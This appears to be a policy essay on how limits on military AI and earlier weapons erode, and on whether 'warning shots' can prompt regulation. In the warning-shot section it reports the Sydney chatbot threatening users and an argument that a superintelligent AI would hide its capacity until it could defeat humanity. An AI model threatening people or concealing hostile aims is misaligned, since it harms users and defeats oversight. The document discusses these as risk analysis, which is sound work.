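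The choice of cases is a more serious problem. The three older limits are famous because they collapsed, and the recent cases drew attention because people died or a dispute became public. These cases can show how limits fail, but not how often. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) mentions a wider range, including limits on crossbows in medieval Europe, handguns in Japan under the shoguns, expanding bullets and cluster munitions. European armies kept using crossbows despite the limits, but few modern armies have issued expanding bullets to their infantry, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. To measure how often limits fail, researchers would have to list every limit in force on some date and track what happened to each. Without that evidence, these seven cases cannot show that limits on military AI will probably erode.

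Human control may never have been a settled norm. Sweijs and Romansky counted at least seven international initiatives on military AI, but found little agreement that could guide what states do, beyond using AI in ways that follow existing law and reduce harm. Human control does badly on all three conditions that they say help a norm spread: important states will accept it, others can check compliance, and someone can enforce it.

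This objection refutes the claim that "meaningful human control" has eroded internationally, because states cannot abandon a standard they never agreed on. It does not apply to the narrower, definite limits that particular organisations had and that later eroded. The US Army told its Patriot units not to use automatic mode, Israeli analysts reportedly needed two human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and Google promised not to build AI for weapons.

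AI may reduce civilian harm. If software identifies targets better than tired or angry people do, an army could review less and still kill fewer civilians, and losing the old limit would be an improvement. A program that compared satellite images might have saved the school in Minab. But the number of mistakes also depends on the number of attacks. If staff choose 100 targets a day and get 10 percent wrong, they make 10 mistakes a day. If software halves the error rate but lets the army attack 430 targets a day, as Israel did in the first weeks in Gaza, the daily mistakes rise to about 22.

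Those error rates are invented, and a different pair could reverse the result. To make the case for AI, an army would have to publish the error rates of both methods, the number of attacks under each, and the civilian deaths it accepted per attack.

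## What the cases mean for strategies that rely on a warning shot

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect governments to act only after something has gone visibly wrong. They hope for a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe that convinces people to act. Their strategy is to prepare proposals and find allies, wait for such an event, and push the proposals through while attention is high.

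Relying on a warning shot is attractive because governments seldom regulate a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, and rules written before the evidence arrives may be bad. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that much stronger regulation may eventually be necessary, but that the case for it will depend on better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. War is a good place to test the strategy because several alarming events have already happened there, and people's responses are on record.

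### Research on focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon described how such moments work in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews about American health and transport policy. In his account, problems, proposals and political conditions develop mostly separately, but a crisis or an election can bring them together and open a "policy window". The window soon closes because people think they have dealt with the problem, lose interest, or discover what a solution would cost. That leaves too little time to develop a good proposal after the window opens, so the advocates who succeed are usually those who already had one.

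Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, that causes harm or signals greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the next year Congress passed an oil pollution law after similar bills had stalled since the 1970s. After earthquakes, Congress discussed prevention because scientists and engineers had organised to demand it. No such group had organised around hurricanes, so Congress talked mostly about relief.

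This research supports preparing for a shock much more than waiting for one. It also comes from domestic policy in one country, where a legislature could change the law and courts could enforce it. A limit on war is harder to establish because rival governments have to accept it too, and the armed force that caused the shock often controls the evidence.

### Four conditions for a warning to work

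A strategy that relies on a warning shot can work only if the warning comes while people can still change course. They must also trace the harm to its real cause, and someone must have a response ready that the authorities can adopt and enforce.

The strategy works only if all four requirements are met, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a 70 percent chance of being met once the earlier ones have been. The chance of success is then 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. Advocates fully control only their own preparation. If they raise the chance of being ready from 70 to 95 percent, the chance of success rises to about 33 percent. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the strategy would still fail about two times out of three.

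Even a warning that meets all four conditions can push policy the wrong way. It helps only if people come away wanting less of the technology, or at least more control over it, and military events often have the opposite effect. An officer who sees software find targets in minutes will probably want more of it, and so will a government that fears its rivals have the same software. The public may also ask for more robots after seeing them destroyed in place of soldiers.

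### Why some people expect no clear warning

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, argues that the concept of a warning shot is circular. Calling something a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because people who already fear the danger will see a warning and everyone else will see a minor bug. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023. People found its threats funny because it could not carry them out, and they soon got used to them. Near misses can even reassure people. Some treat the close calls of the Cold War as proof that nuclear weapons are safe, since no city was destroyed.

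Gwern's argument is strongest against people who say they will act after a warning but never specify what would count as one. It does not show that evidence can never change minds. Torpedo fragments disproved Germany's denial that it had attacked the Sussex and helped change its orders, although the evidence might have achieved little without the American threat.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt to the race towards superintelligence, argues that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make clumsy attempts first. Any survivable disaster would therefore probably involve a much weaker system, and companies could blame the people who misused it or argue that a smarter model would have refused to help. The piece also contrasts AI with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's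 engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes and fix them, whereas AI developers usually retrain a misbehaving model without learning exactly what went wrong.

The companion paper's main historical example is COVID-19. Many experts thought a laboratory accident might have started the pandemic, yet by August 2025 research that makes viruses more dangerous continued around the world with few new limits, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. Researchers still dispute where the virus came from, which shows how much the response to a disaster depends on tracing its cause. The paper's other example, the attacks of 11 September 2001, shows how people who are prepared can use a crisis to pursue a goal they already had. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, and they used the attacks to justify it even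 though Iraq was largely unrelated to them.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development object to hoping for warning shots. They find it callous to look forward to a disaster, and they doubt the public would understand one. Suppose an AI system running hospital equipment decided to let patients die. Local news might first report a power cut in one hospital and a faulty update in another. By the time investigators found the common cause, most people would have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story. These campaigners think people have to understand the danger beforehand, so the movement should spend its time explaining it with existing evidence.

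Supporters of preparation accept much of this, but they argue that partial, visible failures are more likely than older theories assumed, because companies replace their models often and AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others. They add that if the failures are ambiguous, deciding in advance how to interpret them matters even more. Other people value accidents mainly for what engineers can learn from them, as they do from plane crashes. That requires access to evidence like a plane's wreckage, which outsiders did not have after the Minab strike.

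### Five shocks against the four conditions

All five events happened, so the table leaves out the first condition. It also leaves out every limit that eroded without producing a shock.

| Event | Did it come in time? | Did people trace the cause? | Was anyone ready to respond? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lusitania, 1915 | Yes, almost two years before Germany dropped all limits | Yes | The United States, with old rules to cite and a credible threat | Germany spared large liners but kept sinking freighters |
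| Guernica, 1937 | Yes, two years before the world war | Mostly, despite Franco's denial | The League of Nations, but it could not enforce anything | Conditional promises, which soon failed |
| Ypres, 1915 | Yes, before gas became routine | Yes, at once | Hardly anyone; no neutral government is known to have protested officially | Britain used chlorine five months later |
| Libya, 2020 | Yes, if a drone did choose its own target | No | Campaigners, with treaty talks already under way | Governments still failed to agree on treaty negotiations |
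| Minab, 2026 | Late for targeting software, which was already in wide use | The missile, but not the software's share | Campaigners and some senators | Hearings and proposals, but no tighter rules in force |

The sinking of the Lusitania came closest to meeting every condition, but Germany promised to protect merchant ships in general only after two more incidents, involving the Arabic and the Sussex. The use of gas at Ypres and the bombing of Guernica were easy enough to trace, but no government was both able and willing to punish those responsible. After Libya and Minab, campaigners had detailed proposals, but nobody could establish what the machine had done.

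Preparation has therefore improved since 1915, while the evidence has become harder to get. Better proposals would not have helped much after Minab. A rule requiring the Pentagon to keep and release records of how its officers chose the target would have helped more, but governments would have needed to adopt it before the strike.

### How gradual erosion weakens a warning

Limits can erode without ever causing alarm if no single step is dramatic enough. The Israeli army reportedly began to accept one human source instead of two to confirm a Lavender prediction. The Pentagon added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and later stopped saying whether any weapon had needed its senior review. None of these changes is a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because they are not sudden and the public learns of them late or never. The hypothetical army that cut its review time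 by a fifth at each revision likewise went from 20 minutes to two without provoking an objection.

Erosion also changes how people interpret a shock when one comes. By then the practice behind it looks normal, so investigators look for whatever was unusual that day. At Minab they found an old database entry. Updating the database would be sensible, but it would not change the system that let American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. In 2003, when similar work took about 2,000 people, an officer might have found that pace the most alarming part of the incident.

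The bombing of cities is the best historical evidence for this effect. Guernica filled front pages around the world. The Tokyo raid of March 1945 killed dozens of times as many people, but it came after years of raids on cities and caused very little protest in the countries that carried it out or supported it. Public horror therefore did not depend only on the number of deaths.

The comparison is imperfect because the American and British publics were watching someone else's war in 1937, while in 1945 their own side was bombing an enemy that many of them hated. Censorship and misleading official language also hid much of what happened. Habit doesn't explain the response to gas at Ypres well, since gas was new and shocking in April 1915 and neutral governments still failed to protest. Habit is one reason shocks lose their force, but wartime loyalty may be a stronger one.

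A strategy that relies on several warnings is especially vulnerable to people getting used to them. If three events were independent and each had the earlier 24 percent chance of leading to effective action, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.76³, or about 56 percent. If each failure instead made the next event seem more ordinary and halved its chance, to 12 and then 6 percent, the chance of at least one success would be about 37 percent. The earliest warning is the most valuable under these invented numbers, but it usually does the least damage and has the weakest evidence behind it. The report about Libya was a warning of this kind.

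### When shocks restored a limit

Some shocks did reverse the erosion of limits. The Sussex crisis led Germany to put its submarines back under the prize rules after months of looser orders. After two mistaken Patriot shootdowns in 2003, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire. The uproar over the Shehade bombing of 2002 helped persuade the Israeli air force to use a much smaller bomb the next year. After the sarin attack on Ghouta in 2013, the threat of air strikes led Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention.

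These cases show that people can still respond to a shock after limits have eroded gradually. In each case, people knew who had caused the deaths, and they could return to an earlier rule or practice. Someone also had power over the force responsible, whether a foreign government, a headquarters or the force's own leaders. Not all the restored limits lasted. Germany kept its pledge for nine months, and Syria was dropping chlorine within a year.

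A shock can therefore restore a limit more easily than it can create one. States have never agreed on how much human control an attack requires, so after a disaster they would have no common standard to restore. This is a reason to agree on a standard beforehand, even for people who remain confident that a warning will come.

### Fixed baselines with agreed triggers

The most direct answer to a shifting baseline is to write down today's practice and compare every later change with it. The Pentagon already does this for weapon costs. Since the early 1980s, American law has required it to notify Congress when the unit cost of a major weapon rises too far above its baseline. The Pentagon could avoid a breach by setting a new baseline, so Congress later added a comparison with the original estimate. A rise of 25 percent over the current baseline, or 50 percent over the original one, now ends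 a programme unless the defence secretary certifies that it should continue.

An army could treat targeting the same way. It could record how long officers spend on each proposed target, how many they approve in a shift and what share they reject. If the review time had fallen sharply since the starting date, or the rejection rate was close to zero, the army would have to stop adding targets until an inspector from outside the command had examined the process. This rule would work even if no event shocked anyone and nobody remembered the old practice.

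A trigger depends on people being willing to act on it. In 2024 the Pentagon certified the Sentinel nuclear missile to continue although its estimated cost had risen by 81 percent. Review time is also easier to fake than cost, since an officer can leave a file open for 20 minutes without reading it. A baseline set now would treat practices that have already loosened as the acceptable standard. An older rule, such as the reported Israeli requirement for two human sources, would make a better baseline where one exists.

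### Bright lines

Schelling's argument about gas suggests choosing limits so simple that enemies can recognise them without negotiating. The proposed American ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon is close to such a limit. In August 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), suggested another. They warned that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people on their own (*UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, Brussels Times, 2026).

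A rule against machines that target people would still allow ship defences, since those mostly shoot at missiles, and it would ban what the public most dislikes. It would also make it easier to stop the gradual expansion of autonomous weapons' targets from missiles to vehicles to soldiers, because the last step would clearly break the rule.

The weakness of such a line is that an army can obey it while removing most of what it was meant to protect. A person approved the targets in Gaza and Minab. If approval in 20 seconds is enough to comply, armies will have an incentive to keep the person and shorten the review. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the drone that killed a soldier had a pilot, which was the difficulty in Libya.

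### Incident records

Aviation shows how people can learn from events that frighten only those involved. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed. The government then set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, and had NASA run it so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

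The Senate's draft defence bill would create a repository of failures and near misses for similar reasons. Such a repository might have made the Army take Patriot's 1991 near misses more seriously.

But an army decides for itself what counts as an incident, so its records could leave out a strike like the one at Minab. Pilots also have a strong personal interest in safe aircraft, while civilians killed by a targeting error cannot file a report. If only the armed forces can read the records, they might still improve training but will do little for public debate. The aviation system was created only after a crash, so this measure may itself depend on a warning.

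### Permissions that expire

Legislators can force a debate by giving a rule an end date, as American law on collecting phone records shows. Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was collecting records of most Americans' calls. The legal authority for the programme was due to expire in June 2015, so Congress had to decide what to do even though two years had passed since the revelation, and it ended the bulk collection.

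An end date can also remove a limit. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. For military AI, end dates should therefore apply to exceptions to a restriction, not to the restriction itself. A waiver for an autonomous weapon could last one year, for example, after which the weapon would return to full senior review unless officials publicly justified an extension.

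Renewal easily becomes routine, particularly in wartime, when legislators fear that voters will blame them for taking a weapon away from soldiers. Scheduled reviews can also loosen a rule. Under Pentagon practice, officials had to reissue or cancel the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons after about ten years, and the version they reissued had wider exemptions. President Trump's order for annual reviews will give officials many more chances to tighten the text or gradually weaken it.

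### The ban on blinding lasers

Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before it caused a disaster. In the 1980s Sweden began warning that armies could use lasers to blind soldiers permanently. The ICRC then held several meetings of doctors, lawyers and military experts, and described what sudden, incurable blindness would mean for the victims. By 1995 the United States was developing lasers that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale.

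Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes that year, and the Pentagon dropped its opposition to a ban in September. On 13 October 1995 a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons. It took effect in 1998. No army is known to have used such weapons widely since.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers avoids the "sole object" loophole in the 1899 declaration on gas. It covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so adding another purpose does not make the weapon legal. It still permits lasers that guide bombs or measure distance, even if they blind someone by accident, and it lets armies dazzle people temporarily.

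Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the ban on blinding lasers because it was negotiated under the same convention they are using, which requires every state to agree. But blinding lasers were easy to give up. Few armies had them, they promised no great advantage, and soldiers found the injury horrifying. Governments could also define the weapon by what it was designed to do. Autonomy, by contrast, is useful in many weapons, several armies already depend on it, and a software update can add it to a drone without changing how the drone looks. The laser ban shows that states can act before a disaster, but it is weak evidence that they will do so when the weapon matters to them.

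### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have tried to repeat that success since 2013. Digital Watch records that experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, before governments set up the formal expert group. In 2023 governments instructed the group to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That wording let governments work on a text while still disagreeing about whether it would bind them.

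Support for going further grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70. In March 2026 the Dutch chair told Reuters that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026). According to a UN transcript, the chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states accepted a text defining the weapons, but also that campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

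The UN General Assembly has held votes on the issue as well, and these need no consensus.

| Vote | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 |
| General Assembly committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 |
| October 2026 | 163 | Not given in the campaign's headline |

The last figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The totals changed little, but the United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the one in 2025. A large majority did not stop the most powerful military from moving away from it. The resolutions are not binding, so a vote for one commits a government to less than a treaty would. According to JURIST, the campaign counted 98 states during the November 2026 conference that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

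That conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Deen (2026) interviewed Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, who gave a personal account of the week in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. According to Rauf, Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak, and the conference never formally adopted its agenda. After talks through the last night, governments told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Rauf said they avoided the word "negotiate" and, at Russia's insistence, dropped the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions".

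The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Negotiators told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work.

The wording partly supports the Swiss view, because the experts now have to produce an instrument instead of a set of elements for one. Limits can also grow through small steps. But the talks took 13 years to get this far, while Ukraine's purchases of drones with AI features went from almost nothing to thousands within a few years. Any one government can still block the result in 2028.

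The Minab strike seems to have made little difference in Geneva. It happened nine months before the conference, and the main opponents of a treaty did not drop their opposition. The strike may have won over some undecided governments, but the number of supporters had been rising before it.

If the talks fail again, the treaty's supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would no longer need Russian or American consent, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out, at least at first. Rauf thinks the choice will depend on what the experts achieve by 2028 and on whether the majority has the political will to leave.

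Either route might miss the practice that has changed most, in which a person approves targets proposed by software. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Because a person approved the targets that Lavender and Maven proposed, a treaty with that description could enter into force without changing how either program is used.
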